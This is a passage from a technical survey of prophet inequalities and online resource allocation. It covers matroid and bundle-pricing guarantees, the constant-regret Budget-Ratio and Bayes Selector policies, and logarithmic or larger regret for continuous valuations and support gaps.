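The guarantee approaches one because the seats are interchangeable, so any free seat can go to an unexpectedly valuable offer whenever it arrives. By contrast, suppose a conference has 100 topics and one slot reserved for each. The organiser can accept up to 100 talks, but each topic is a separate problem with one slot. If every topic has a talk certain to be worth 1, followed by a long shot worth 1 on average, she earns only about half of the prophet's value. With ten topics and ten slots for each, her guarantee is the one for k = 10.

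The conference is an example of a matroid. In a matroid, every subset of an acceptable set is acceptable, and a smaller acceptable set can always add some member of a larger one and stay acceptable. For every matroid, some policy guarantees one half. Bayrak, Pınar and Vohra (2026), in *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming*, credit this result to Kleinberg and Weinberg (2012). The guarantee is the same as for one item, so the worst-case loss is no greater for any matroid than for a single item.

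Further constraints on the same requests increase the loss. For example, if the organiser can also accept only one talk per university, each accepted talk blocks both a topic and a university. *Matroid Prophet Inequalities and Bayesian Mechanism Design* shows that with p matroid constraints at once, the prophet earns at most order p times as much as the seller.

Bayrak and colleagues give a simple reason for this kind of decline when supplies are divisible. Suppose there are K resources, and the seller tries to give each request, on average, 1/(K + 1) of what the prophet would give it. On average, at most 1/(K + 1) of each resource is then used up. Even if the shortages never coincide, the scarcest resource has at least 1 − K/(K + 1) = 1/(K + 1) of its supply left on average, which is just enough for the next request. With two resources, the fraction is one third.

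### Buyers who want several goods

Now suppose each buyer wants a bundle, such as a trip of up to d flights. The seller posts a price for each flight, and each buyer takes the set of remaining flights that suits him best. *Optimal Item Pricing in Online Combinatorial Auctions* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2022) proves that some prices guarantee 1/(d + 1) of the hindsight optimum.

Their proof uses prices that satisfy a balance condition. The expected surplus of a bundle that a buyer might receive in the prophet's allocation is the expected amount by which its value there exceeds the total price of its items. If there is one copy of each item, the condition is that each item's price equals the total expected surplus of all the bundles that contain it. These surpluses themselves depend on the prices, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices satisfying the condition exist.

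Let Z be the total surplus of all the bundles. If earlier buyers have taken an item from a bundle, the revenue from that item covers the bundle's surplus. If all its items remain, the intended buyer can still obtain that surplus. The seller's policy therefore achieves at least Z. The prophet's value is at most Z plus the sum of the prices. Each bundle counts towards at most d prices, so the sum of the prices is at most dZ and the prophet's value is at most (d + 1)Z. For one good, the balanced price is typically H/2.

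The bound is tight for item prices. Suppose there are three goods and two buyers. The first buyer wants any one good and values it at 1. The second needs all three, and values them together at 2.99 with probability 0.99 and at 100 otherwise. If the three prices add up to less than 3, at least one good costs less than 1, so the first buyer takes a good and the second can no longer get all three. If the prices add up to 3 or more, the second buyer buys only when his value is 100, which contributes 1 on average. The expected value is 1 in both cases, compared with 3.96 for the prophet.

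A seller who can turn the first buyer away also earns 3.96, so lack of foresight does not cause this loss. The limit of 1/(d + 1) therefore applies to item pricing, and other policies may do better. If each buyer wants one particular pair of goods, item prices guarantee 1/3. Correa and colleagues cite a policy with adaptive thresholds that guarantees 0.337, and they prove that no policy can guarantee more than 3/7.

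The second buyer is difficult because the goods are worthless to him separately. A valuation is subadditive if a bundle is never worth more than the combined value of any two parts it is split into. Sun and colleagues report that Correa and Cristi recently proved a constant guarantee for all such valuations, however many goods there are. For the narrower class called XOS, the guarantee is one half. An XOS buyer has several possible uses for the goods, and each good has a fixed value in each use. He values a bundle at its total in the use where that total is highest.

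With more units of each good, the guarantee can again approach one. Alaei extends his rule to many kinds of goods by running it separately for each kind. If there are at least k units of every kind, each buyer wants at most one unit of each, and the goods have diminishing returns, the seller again gets at least 1 − 1/√(k + 3) of the best possible value, regardless of the number of kinds.

A larger supply improves the guarantee only if the requests do not grow with it. Jiang, Ma and Zhang also study requests that may take up any part of the capacity, like loads for a single removal van. The best guarantee against the fluid benchmark is then 1/(3 + e^(−2)), or about 0.319. A valuable load that fills the whole van may come last, so the van must still be empty with sufficient probability. Contrary to Alaei's rule, the seller therefore prefers to accept a load in the runs where the van is fullest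 but still has room for it, which keeps the van empty in other runs.

### Constraints that make the loss grow

The most general constraints in this literature are downward-closed, meaning that if the seller may accept a set of requests, she may also accept any subset of it. Under such constraints, accepting one request early can rule out almost all the others.

A tour operator can run only one of 500,000 possible tours. Each tour has six places for six particular customers, and each customer is worth 1 with probability 1/6 and otherwise 0. All six customers of a given tour are worth 1 with probability 1/46,656, so at least one tour almost certainly fills up, and the prophet earns about 6. The operator commits to a tour when she accepts her first customer. The other five customers on that tour are worth 5/6 in total on average, so she earns at most about 1.83 on average.

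With L places per tour and enough tours, the prophet earns about L while the operator earns less than 2, so more capacity now reduces her share of what the prophet earns. This requires the number of tours to grow roughly like L^L, so with n customers in all, the loss factor is of order log n, up to log-log terms.

That was the worst known case until Rubinstein and Singla (2026) proved in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* that when values can differ in size, the loss factor can be of order log² n, again up to log-log terms. An older method already guaranteed a loss no worse than this. It sorts the values into about log n size classes and concentrates on one of them, losing one logarithmic factor by ignoring the other classes and another within the chosen class.

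In their hard instance, the seller must decide on the smallest requests first. The instance is a tree with L layers, in which each node stands for a group of requests. A group at depth ℓ has L^ℓ requests, each worth L^(−ℓ) with probability 1/L² and otherwise nothing, so a group in which every request has value is worth 1 at any depth. The seller may accept only requests from groups on a single path from the root to a leaf, and the deepest groups arrive first.

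The prophet finds a path on which a fixed share of the requests succeed, so he earns an amount of order L. The seller has three sources of value, and all of them are small:

- In the layers where she accepts only a tiny part of any group, she gains little.
- Once she has taken more than a fraction of order 1/L² of some group, she is committed to the path above it. The requests higher up that path succeed with probability only 1/L², as she had no way to choose the path for their sake.
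- In the layer where she commits, she can earn a fraction of order 1/L, as in the example of the tours. But this is one layer out of L, so it adds only a fraction of order 1/L² to her share of the total.

Rubinstein and Singla fit this tree into n requests by letting groups in the same layer share some requests. They keep the overlaps small with an error-correcting code, which chooses sets so that any two differ in most of their members. If the overlaps were large, the seller could take many small requests and still have many paths to choose from.

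The extra logarithm depends on the order of arrival. For fixed values that are unknown to the seller and arrive in random order, Rubinstein and Singla give a policy that loses only an O(log n) factor. It divides the sequence into blocks and considers only the largest values in the first block, smaller ones in the next, and so on. The seller can thus make her most valuable choices before smaller ones restrict them, which she cannot do when the order is worst-case.

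## Few possible values: how adapting keeps the loss bounded

Arlotto and Gurvich proved that a single constant bounds the regret for every number of buyers n and every number of seats k, as long as the buyers' values come from one fixed distribution with finitely many values. The constant is the highest value times a factor that depends only on the probability of the least likely value. Their proof constructs a policy that stays within this bound by responding to the number of seats left.

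### Only two neighbouring values are in doubt

The prophet fills his seats from the highest value down. Suppose five values are equally likely and there are 350 seats for 1,000 buyers. He turns away a buyer with the highest value only if more than 350 buyers have it. The average is 200, and 350 is 12 standard deviations above that. He accepts a buyer with the fourth-highest value only if fewer than 350 buyers have one of the top three values, and on average 600 do. Both events are practically impossible, so the only uncertainty is how many buyers with the second- and third-highest values he accepts.

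Arlotto and Gurvich make this precise with midpoints. The midpoint of a value is the ratio of seats to buyers at which the seats cover, on average, everyone with a higher value and half of the buyers with that value. In the example, the second value has midpoint 0.3 and the third has midpoint 0.5. The ratio of 0.35 lies between these midpoints, so the second and third values form the relevant pair. If f is the smallest probability in the distribution, then on average the prophet turns away at most 1/(2f) buyers with values above the pair and accepts at most 1/(2f) buyers with values below it. With five equally likely values, each bound is 2.5 buyers, however large n is.

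An online policy can therefore come within a constant of the prophet if, almost until the end, it accepts everyone above the pair, rejects everyone below it, and avoids giving seats to the lower value of the pair that it will need for the higher one.

### Letting the ratio decide

Arlotto and Gurvich's Budget-Ratio policy does this by tracking only the ratio of seats left to buyers left. The seller accepts a buyer if the ratio is at least the midpoint of his value, and she always accepts the highest value while seats last. The rule uses the probabilities of the values but not their sizes.

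If each buyer's value is equally likely to be 3, 2 or 1, the seller always accepts a 3. She accepts a 2 if the ratio of seats left to buyers left is at least 1/2, and a 1 if it is at least 5/6. With 4,000 seats for 10,000 buyers, the ratio starts at 0.4, so at first she accepts only 3s. About a third of buyers have value 3, which is less than 0.4, so the ratio rises. After about 6,000 buyers, she has 2,000 seats for the remaining 4,000, and the ratio has reached 1/2. By then she has turned away about 2,000 buyers with value 2. She loses nothing by this, because the prophet accepts only about 667 of the 2s, and about 1,333 are still to come.

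Once the ratio is at 1/2, the rule holds it there. Above 1/2 the seller accepts two thirds of the buyers, which is too many for her stock, so the ratio falls. Below 1/2 she accepts one third, and it rises. Let Y be the number of seats left minus half the number of buyers left. Each buyer moves Y up or down by 1/2, and the move is towards zero with probability 2/3. The probability of a deviation therefore falls exponentially with its size. Over a long sequence, Y is five or more seats away from zero only about 0.15% of the time, regardless of n. If the seller instead accepted buyers at a fixed rate of one half, the typical deviation would grow like √n.

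The general proof is similar. Near the midpoint of a value with probability f, the rule pulls the ratio back at an average rate of at least f/2 seats per buyer. The deviation Y matters only when it is a sizeable fraction of s, the number of buyers left. The chance of that falls exponentially in s, so it is substantial only when few buyers remain. These chances add up to a constant over the whole sequence, so on average the ratio leaves its band only a constant number of buyers before the end. The seller loses at most the highest value on each of those buyers.

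For the three-value example with n/2 seats, the loss can be computed exactly. The prophet accepts every 3 and fills his other seats with 2s, apart from negligibly rare runs when n is large. Give every seat a base value of 2, so that a 3 adds 1 and a 1 subtracts 1. Any policy's shortfall in a run is then

2 × (seats left empty) + (3s turned away) + (1s accepted).

Decisions about 2s do not appear in this formula and matter only through the stock they leave for later. The best online policy accepts a 2 exactly when the ratio is at least 1/2, just as the Budget-Ratio policy does, and its regret tends to 2/3 as n grows. The Budget-Ratio policy's regret is only slightly higher, because it sometimes accepts a 1 too readily near the end. The limit is the same for every fixed starting ratio strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, since the rule moves the ratio to 1/2 from any of these starting points. In Arlotto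 and Gurvich's computations, the regret is also nearly constant in k, with jumps where the seats exactly cover all buyers above some value.

Because the Budget-Ratio policy ignores the sizes of the values, it makes mistakes near the end. Suppose the three values were 10, 2 and 1, with one seat and two buyers left. The policy accepts a 2, although the last buyer is worth 4.33 on average. Such a mistake can lose more if the values are further apart, but it occurs only when few buyers remain.

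### Why a fixed plan loses √n

Suppose the values 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely and there are n/2 seats. The natural non-adaptive policy follows the fluid plan, accepting every 3, half of the 2s and no 1s until the seats run out. Each buyer then has a 1/2 chance of acceptance.

After t buyers, the number the plan would have accepted has mean t/2 and standard deviation ½√t. When √n buyers remain, the mean is √n/2 below capacity, which is about one standard deviation. In about 16% of runs with 10,000 buyers, the seller sells her last seat with at least 100 buyers still to come, and she misses every later 3. Arlotto and Gurvich use the same example but give a standard deviation of ¼√t, which puts the capacity two standard deviations away. This appears to be a slip, since t fair coin tosses have variance t/4. It does not affect their theorem.

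When demand under the plan is low, seats stay empty instead. An accepted buyer is worth 8/3 on average, so the total loss is 8/3 times the average number of empty seats, or about 0.53√n. With 10,000 buyers, the loss is about 53, compared with 0.67 for a seller who watches the ratio.

Choosing other probabilities cannot remove this loss. Let B be the number of buyers that a non-adaptive policy would accept if seats were unlimited. If B falls short of k, each empty seat adds 2 to the loss. If B exceeds k by u, the seats run out with at least u buyers still to come, and on average a third of the buyers the policy misses have value 3. Its expected loss is therefore at least a third of the average distance between B and k.

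B is a sum of independent coin tosses, so the policy can make it predictable only by accepting almost everybody in some periods and almost nobody in others. If the policy accepts every 3 and no 1s, its acceptance probability is always between 1/3 and 2/3. The standard deviation of B is then at least 0.47√n, and the expected loss is at least about 0.12√n. To reduce the variance further, the policy must reject 3s or accept 1s. Each period in which it rejects a 3 or accepts a 1 with probability above one half adds at least 1/6 to the expected loss. To keep the expected loss of order √n, the policy can therefore have at most order √n such periods, and the other periods still give B a standard deviation of order √n.

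Arlotto and Gurvich prove this for any distribution with finitely many values. Their theorem covers capacities from (f₁ + ε)n to (1 − f_m − ε)n, where f₁ and f_m are the probabilities of the highest and lowest values and ε is half the smallest probability. For three equally likely values, that range contains only n/2, but the argument above works for any fixed ratio of capacity to n strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

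Small capacities are an exception. With n/6 seats, a non-adaptive seller who accepts only 3s until she sells out almost always matches the prophet, because on average n/3 buyers have value 3 and it doesn't matter which of them get the seats. Arlotto and Gurvich bound her regret by a₂/(4ε), where a₂ is the second-highest value, whenever k is at most (f₁ − ε)n. The fluid plan loses about 0.45√n here, because it spreads sales over the whole sequence by accepting each 3 with probability 1/2, so seats can still be empty at the end. Vera and Banerjee (2019), in *The Bayesian Prophet*, cite the √n result as if it applied to every static policy, which is broader than what Arlotto and Gurvich prove.

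### Why following the updated plan is not always enough

One fix is to solve the fluid problem again before each buyer, using the remaining seats and buyers, and to accept that buyer with the probability the new plan gives. Wu and coauthors proposed this adaptive index policy in 2015, and Arlotto and Gurvich analyse it.

Let R = K/s be the current ratio, where K is the number of seats left and s the number of buyers left. Averaged over the current buyer's possible values, the new plan accepts him with probability exactly R. The expected number of seats after this decision is therefore K − K/s, and dividing by the s − 1 remaining buyers gives K/s again. The ratio is thus a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one, so it does not drift towards safe values or away from dangerous ones.

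With n/2 seats, this does little harm. The ratio starts midway between 1/3, where the plan begins to turn away 3s, and 2/3, where it begins to accept 1s, and it usually reaches neither until the last few buyers. With n/3 seats, a degenerate capacity, the ratio starts at 1/3. The seller turns away some 3s whenever it is below 1/3 and accepts some 2s whenever it is above. In many runs she does both, which the prophet never does, because he accepts 2s only if there are too few 3s to fill his seats. With 3,600 buyers and 1,200 seats, she accepts about 17.5 buyers with values below 3 on average, while the prophet accepts 11.3.

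The table gives the expected regret of three policies for values 3, 2 and 1 with equal probabilities.

| Policy | n/2 seats, n = 3,600 | n/2 seats, n = 360,000 | n/3 seats, n = 3,600 | n/3 seats, n = 360,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid plan, fixed in advance | 32 | 319 | 23 | 226 |
| Fluid plan, re-solved before each buyer | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6 | 64 |
| Budget-Ratio | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The Budget-Ratio policy does well with n/3 seats because it accepts every 3 and no 2s until the ratio reaches 1/2. If unusually few 3s arrive, the ratio rises, and by the time it reaches 1/2 there is almost certainly room for some 2s. If unusually many 3s arrive, the seats run out, but they have all gone to 3s.

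Jasin and Kumar's 2012 re-solving policy for networks of resources has the same weakness. Li and Zhang (2026), in *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret*, note that its regret is bounded at nondegenerate capacities but can grow like √n at degenerate ones.

### Paying the prophet to follow

The drift proof compares the seller's whole path with the prophet's allocation. Vera and Banerjee found a shorter proof, which they call compensated coupling. Before each decision, the prophet starts with the seller's current stock and knows all the remaining values. If the seller's action fits some optimal plan from there, he follows it without compensation. If it doesn't, he still follows it but receives compensation equal to the value he loses by doing so. He then continues from the seller's new position.

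Suppose there are two seats and the values 2, 2, 3, 1, 1 arrive in that order. The prophet can earn 5.

- The seller rejects the first 2. He has no objection, since he can use the other 2.
- She rejects the second 2. Now he objects, because his best total falls from 5 to 4, and he receives 1.
- She accepts the 3, rejects the next 1 and accepts the last one. He agrees each time.

She earns 4, so her regret is 1, the same as the payment.

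This always works. Let V_t be the most the prophet could earn in this run from the seller's position with t buyers to go. His payment for her next action is V_t minus the sum of the value she collects and V_{t−1}. Over the whole sequence, all the intermediate V's cancel, so the payments add up to the prophet's initial optimum minus her total. Taking averages gives

regret = Σ_t P(he objects at t) × E[payment | he objects at t].

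The identity holds for any online policy because it assumes nothing about how the seller chooses. It also removes the need to describe the prophet's original allocation, which may differ greatly from the seller's even when their totals are the same.

### The action least likely to draw an objection

The identity suggests choosing the action to which the prophet is least likely to object, a policy Vera and Banerjee call the Bayes Selector. The seller doesn't need the exact probabilities. For identical seats, a version based on simple upper bounds accepts a value whenever the updated fluid plan would accept at least half of the remaining buyers with that value. This is the Budget-Ratio rule. The index policy uses the fraction in the fluid plan as the probability of accepting a value, while the Bayes Selector rounds that fraction to 0 or 1.

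Suppose a buyer with value a_j arrives when the seller has K seats left and t buyers remain, including him. Let p_j be the probability that a buyer's value is a_j, and P_j the probability that it is a_j or higher. To bound the regret, the seller accepts him if K/t is at least P_j − p_j/2.

If she rejects him, the prophet objects only if he wants every remaining buyer with value a_j. Then all the buyers with value a_j or higher must fit into the K seats. On average there are tP_j of them, but K is less than tP_j − tp_j/2, so their number must be more than tp_j/2 below average.

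If she accepts him, the prophet objects only when later buyers with higher values can fill all K seats, which requires their number to be at least tp_j/2 above average. A standard bound on binomial tails limits the probability of either event to e^(−p_j²t/2).

A buyer with value a_j arrives with probability p_j in each period. The expected number of objections over such buyers is therefore at most p_j Σ_t e^(−p_j²t/2), which is at most 2/p_j. No payment exceeds the highest value, r_max, and the prophet never objects when she accepts a buyer with that value. This gives

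regret ≤ r_max · Σ 2/p_j,

where the sum runs over all values except the highest. Neither n nor k appears in the bound, and k need not grow in proportion to n.

For three equally likely values, the bound is 3 × (6 + 6) = 36, while the actual regret with n/2 seats is about 0.67. They differ partly because almost all payments in this example are 1, not 3, and partly because the bound on the chance of an objection is loose. The table shows that chance when the seller has half as many seats as buyers left and accepts a 2.

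| Buyers left | Actual chance of an objection | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |

The bound on the average doesn't rule out a far larger loss for an unlucky seller. Vera and Banerjee show that such a loss is very unlikely by observing that there can be d objections only if at least one of them occurs with d or more buyers left. In the three-value example, their bounds imply that the probability of 100 or more objections is below 5%, and that of 200 or more is below 0.02%.

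Estimating the probabilities by simulation adds little to the loss. If each estimate is within Δ_t of the true probability when t buyers are left, the errors add at most 2·r_max·ΣΔ_t to the bound, where r_max is the highest value. With errors of 1/t², this is at most about 3.3·r_max. The estimates can therefore be rough near the end but must be accurate early on, when many decisions remain.

Vera and Banerjee extend the result to values whose distribution changes over time. For each value, they require the random variation in the remaining counts to be small compared with the expected number of remaining buyers with that value. The instance where the first k buyers are certain to have value one and the rest are coin tosses fails this condition, because no buyers with value one are left after the first k to correct a wrong reserve.

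The Bayes Selector is not always optimal. It minimises the chance of an objection now, but does not account for the size of the payment or whether the new position will make later objections more likely. Vera and Banerjee give a variant that minimises the expected payment, and a small matching problem in which the original rule does worse than the best online policy.

### Rare values and irreversible mistakes

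The upper bound grows in proportion to 1/p_j as a value becomes rarer. In the version of Kleinberg's three-value example where the middle value has probability 0.01, the upper bound is about 612 and the lower bound for 10,000 buyers is 3.8. The lower bound also grows like 1/p as the probability p of the middle value falls, so no better policy could remove this dependence.

This dependence comes from the final stretch of about 1/p² buyers. Before then, enough buyers with the middle value remain for the seller to correct earlier decisions about them. The final stretch contains about 1/p such buyers, and a constant fraction of the decisions about them may turn out wrong. A very rare highest value does not cause this problem, because the seller accepts it whenever it appears.

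Some mistakes cannot be reversed even when many buyers remain. A seller with n/3 seats who turns away a buyer offering 3 early on cannot make up the loss if too few later buyers offer 3 to fill her seats. Under the index policy, she takes this risk throughout the sequence, so her regret is of order √n even though the policy responds to every change in stock.

By contrast, a seller who makes only reversible decisions early on doesn't need to correct her plan often. Suppose she has 500,000 seats for a million buyers in the three-value example. If she follows the fluid plan throughout, she loses about 530. If she re-solves it once, with 10,000 buyers left, she loses only about 53. At that point her stock is typically about 500 seats from its expected level of 5,000. She can absorb a deviation of up to about 1,670 seats by changing how many 2s she accepts. After that correction, only the variation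 among the last 10,000 buyers can cause a loss.

*Non-Stationary Online Resource Allocation* (2026) states that regret below order √n requires re-solving in every period. Arlotto and Gurvich's lower bound does not imply this, since it applies only to policies that never respond to their remaining stock. Zhang lists policies with bounded regret, some of which re-solve only about log log n times. Vera and Banerjee describe one such schedule, by Bumpensanti and Wang, which re-solves whenever the number of buyers left has fallen to the 5/6 power of the number at the previous re-solve. Starting from a million buyers, it re-solves when about 100,000, 14,700 and 2,950 are left, and so on.

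The corrections need not be exact either. Li and Zhang's policy adjusts its plan by one small step per buyer and never solves the fluid problem. They prove bounded regret by showing that, on average, the plan is too far from an optimal one in only a bounded number of periods. This works even at degenerate capacities, because the policy can tolerate a small error in the plan while enough buyers of each type remain.

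All these constants depend on the smallest probability. A continuous distribution has no smallest probability, and *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* (2019) shows that for uniform values the regret grows like log n.

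## Many possible values: logarithmic and larger losses

With finitely many values, a seller can turn away a buyer who offers 2, knowing that others will offer exactly the same. With continuous values no two buyers are alike, so she can never fully undo a mistake. Robert Bray's *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* shows that for values uniform on [0, 1], n/2 seats and n of at least 16, the regret of the best policy lies between

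log(n)/16 − 1/4 and log(n + 1)/8,

where log is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 buyers, these bounds are about 0.33 and 1.15. Zhang credits the logarithmic lower bound to a 1998 paper by Lueker as well, which studied knapsack problems.

### The cost of one decision

Suppose t buyers remain, including the current one, and the seller has K seats. Let S be the K-th largest of the other t − 1 values. A prophet in her position would accept the current buyer exactly when his value v is above S, because he would take the seat of the buyer with value S. The seller doesn't know S, so she uses some threshold θ. She makes a mistake when v falls between θ and S, and the mistake costs her |v − S|. If v is uniform, her expected cost for a given S is the area of a triangle:

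(S − θ)²/2.

Averaged over S, this is smallest when θ is the mean of S, and it then equals half the variance of S. With uniform values the mean is 1 − K/t, and the expected cost is

Var(S)/2 = K(t − K) / (2t²(t + 1)) ≤ 1/(8(t + 1)).

A threshold of 1 − K/t accepts a share K/t of all values. Re-solving the fluid plan before each buyer gives the same threshold, so for uniform values, re-solving minimizes the seller's expected loss at each step. By the compensated-coupling identity, her regret is the sum of these expected losses, which is less than log(n + 1)/8.

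For the re-solving policy, the sum even has an exact formula. The ratio K/t has no tendency to rise or fall, and each decision multiplies the average of (K/t)(1 − K/t) by 1 − 1/(t − 1)². Adding up the costs gives

regret = k(n − k) / (2n(n − 1)) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − 2 + 2/(n + 1)).

With two buyers and one seat, this is 1/24, the same as for the best policy. With three buyers and one seat, it is 1/18, slightly more than the best policy's 7/128. With 10,000 buyers and 5,000 seats, it is 0.97, so the best policy's regret is between 0.33 and 0.97.

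To prove the lower bound, Bray counts only the smallest possible loss at each step, however the seller's choice affects her future stock. Her regret is therefore at least the sum of the half-variances along the path her stock follows. Each half-variance is close to 1/(8t) if K is near t/2 and smaller otherwise, so the proof must show that K stays near t/2.

When k = n/2, two facts keep K near t/2. Choosing whom to accept is symmetric with choosing whom to reject, so K is t/2 on average. And a seller with more seats than half the number of remaining buyers accepts at least half the time, which moves K back towards t/2. The variance of K is therefore at most (n − t)/4, as it would be if she tossed a fair coin for each buyer. This variance bound is useful until about √n buyers remain. Bray leaves out the losses from those last √n buyers, which halves the sum. That is why the lower bound has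 1/16 where the upper bound has 1/8.

### Many mistakes, each nearly free

The table shows the cost of one decision when the seller has half as many seats as buyers.

| Buyers left | Chance of a mistake | Average cost of a mistake | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 0.031 | 0.00125 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.0031 | 0.0000125 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 0.00031 | 0.000000125 |

The standard deviation of S is about 1/(2√t). The seller can make a mistake only if the buyer's value is within roughly that distance of her threshold, and she then loses about that much. The chance of a mistake and the size of the loss both fall like 1/√t, so the expected loss falls like 1/t. These expected losses add up like the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like log n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds only about 0.29 to the upper bound.

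Over 10,000 buyers, the re-solving seller makes about 80 mistakes and loses about 1 in total. With three equally likely values, the seller usually loses 1 per mistake but makes fewer than one mistake on average. Bray contrasts a finite number of mistakes that cause large losses with an infinite number that cause almost no loss. His later paper, *Logarithmic Regret in Multisecretary and Online Linear Programs with Continuous Valuations*, extends the logarithmic rate to problems with several resources.

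Real prices come in whole cents, so every real distribution has finitely many values and bounded regret, but the bound can be far too large to be useful. For 1,000 equally likely values between 0 and 1, the general formula from the previous section gives a bound of about 2 million. With up to roughly a million buyers, the uncertainty in S is larger than the spacing between values, so the seller in effect faces continuous values. A rough calculation puts her regret with a million buyers at about log(1,000,000)/8, or 1.7, after which it stops growing.

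### When few values lie near the threshold

For other continuous distributions, the chance of a mistake is about the same, because it depends only on how buyers rank. The loss from each mistake depends on the density of values near the threshold. If the density there is half as high, the same share of buyers is spread over twice the range of values, so each mistake loses about twice as much. The regret remains of order log n as long as the possible values form one interval and the density stays between two positive limits.

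The rate changes if the density falls to zero at the threshold. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2022), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, measure how quickly it falls by an exponent β, defined so that the probability of a value lying within a small distance ε of the threshold is of order ε^(β+1). A uniform distribution has β = 0. With β = 1, the density grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, and with β = 2, in proportion to the square of that distance. A larger β means fewer buyers have values close to the threshold.

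The formal definition works in the other direction. Within each block of possible values, two values whose ranks differ by a share q of all buyers may be at most a constant times q^(1/(β+1)) apart. With t buyers left, the seller is typically wrong about the prophet's cutoff by a share of order 1/√t. This is also her chance of a mistake, and the cost of one is of order t^(−1/(2(β+1))). Multiplying the two and adding over all t gives a regret of order

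n^(1/2 − 1/(2(β+1))) = n^(β/(2(β+1))) for β > 0.

For example, let the density be 4|v − 1/2| on [0, 1], so that β = 1, and let there be n/2 seats. With 10,000 buyers left, the standard error in the cutoff is 0.005 as a share of buyers. This corresponds to a distance in value of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for uniform values.

The exponent is 1/4 for β = 1 and 1/3 for β = 2, so a hundredfold increase in buyers multiplies the regret by about 3.2 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. As β grows, the exponent approaches 1/2, the rate for a seller who never adapts.

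Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this rate, using an argument like the one for Kleinberg's three-value example. The roughly √n buyers whose values are closest to the threshold take the place of the twos. A range of values separates them from the buyers above and below, so each mistake loses at least a certain amount of value.

The constants in this proof are so small that for β = 1 it guarantees a regret of 1 only with around 10⁴⁰ buyers. The proof therefore establishes how fast the regret grows but gives no useful estimate of its size. In simulations with β from 1 to 3, the regret of the re-solving policy grew with the predicted exponents.

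### Crossing a support gap

A support gap is an interval between possible values in which no value can fall. Besbes and colleagues give the example of an online retailer that ships orders from several warehouses to more than 40,000 American zip codes. These zip codes form clusters separated by rivers, mountains and deserts.

Now suppose that half the buyers have values uniform on [0, 1/4], the other half uniform on [3/4, 1], and there are n/2 seats. On average, the buyers from the upper block exactly fill the seats.

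A seller who re-solves the fluid plan before each buyer sets her threshold by the ratio of seats to buyers left. If the ratio is slightly below 1/2, she sets the threshold just above 3/4 and rejects a few buyers from the upper block. If it is slightly above 1/2, she sets the threshold just below 1/4 and accepts a few from the lower block. Since the ratio fluctuates randomly with no tendency to rise or fall, she does both in many runs. She may reject 0.751 and later accept 0.249, for a loss of about 1/2. With uniform values on [0, 1], the same fluctuations cause little loss, because the value she rejects and the value she later accepts are almost equal.

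With 10,000 buyers, she turns away on average about 31 buyers from the upper block and accepts about 31 from the lower. The prophet does each about 20 times. Trading about 11 more upper buyers for lower ones than the prophet does reduces her total by about 5.7, and with a million buyers she would lose about 57. Besbes and colleagues prove that for every continuous distribution with a support gap and buyers on both sides of it, the re-solving policy has regret of order √n at some capacity.

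The same policy lost √n at degenerate capacities when there were finitely many values, but that loss could have come from how it randomised between buyers with equal values. Here no two values are equal, so the gap in the support must be the cause. The loss also depends on the capacity. With n/4 seats, the threshold starts in the middle of the upper block and is unlikely to come near the gap until few buyers remain.

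### Using the gap as the threshold

Besbes and colleagues fix the policy with a rule they call conservativeness with respect to gaps. The seller re-solves as before, but when her planned threshold is close to a support gap, she uses the gap as the threshold instead. In the example, she accepts everyone from the upper block and no one from the lower block.

"Close" means that the share of buyers she plans to accept is within √(2 log t / t) of the share above the gap. With 10,000 buyers left, this is 0.043, so she uses the gap whenever she has between about 4,570 and 5,430 seats. The number of upper-block buyers still to come has a standard deviation of only 50, so if she has more seats than this, the prophet's cutoff will almost certainly be below the gap, and she can safely accept some lower-block buyers. If she has fewer, the cutoff will almost certainly be above the gap, and she can safely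 turn away some upper-block buyers.

Within the range, she can make a mistake only about a buyer whose value lies between an edge of the gap and the prophet's cutoff. That cutoff is usually close to the edge, so the mistake is cheap. The proof bounds her expected cost with t buyers left by a multiple of (log t)/t, which adds up to order (log n)². For β > 0, the corresponding bound is

n^(β/(2(β+1))) × (log n)^((β+2)/(2(β+1))).

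Near the end, the range becomes wide enough to include more than one gap if the distribution has several. To avoid choosing between them, the formal policy keeps its threshold fixed for a final stretch whose length does not depend on n. In the two-block example, this stretch is about the last 178 buyers.

The bound also covers values on a fine grid within each block, such as prices in cents. A grid spacing of δ adds a term of order δ√(n log n), which is small when δ is well below 1/√n.

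Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2022), in *Multi-secretary problem with many types*, simulated the two-block example with up to 100,000 buyers. The regret of re-solving grew like √n, while the repaired policy's regret grew like (log n)².

Another policy in *Dynamic Resource Allocation* does not require the seller to know where the gaps are. She simulates many possible futures, finds the prophet's cutoff S in each, and uses the average of these cutoffs as her threshold. For uniform values on [0, 1], this average is 1 − K/t, the same threshold as re-solving gives. In the two-block example with 10,000 buyers to come and 5,050 seats, re-solving gives a threshold of 0.2475, in the lower block. But S is just above 3/4 in about 16% of futures and just below 1/4 in the others, so its average is about 0.33, inside the gap. With this average as her threshold, the seller accepts only upper-block buyers,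 as she would under the repaired policy.

Besbes and colleagues prove that this policy has the same guarantee as the repaired one, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the seller simulates more futures. It also had lower regret in their simulations, perhaps because it compares the losses from the two kinds of mistake instead of using a range of fixed width.

### Where the extra logarithm comes from

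These results left open whether a support gap makes the problem harder. The best upper bound for two uniform blocks was of order (log n)², while the best lower bound was of order log n, as for a single block. In July 2026, Zhang proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound: with two separated uniform blocks, every policy has regret of at least order (log n)² when the number of seats equals the expected number of upper-block buyers.

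A rough calculation for the two-block example suggests why. Let x be the difference between the seller's stock and the expected number of upper-block buyers still to come, in units of that number's standard deviation, √t/2. If her threshold is in the gap, her expected cost for one decision is about

(1 + x²)/(16t).

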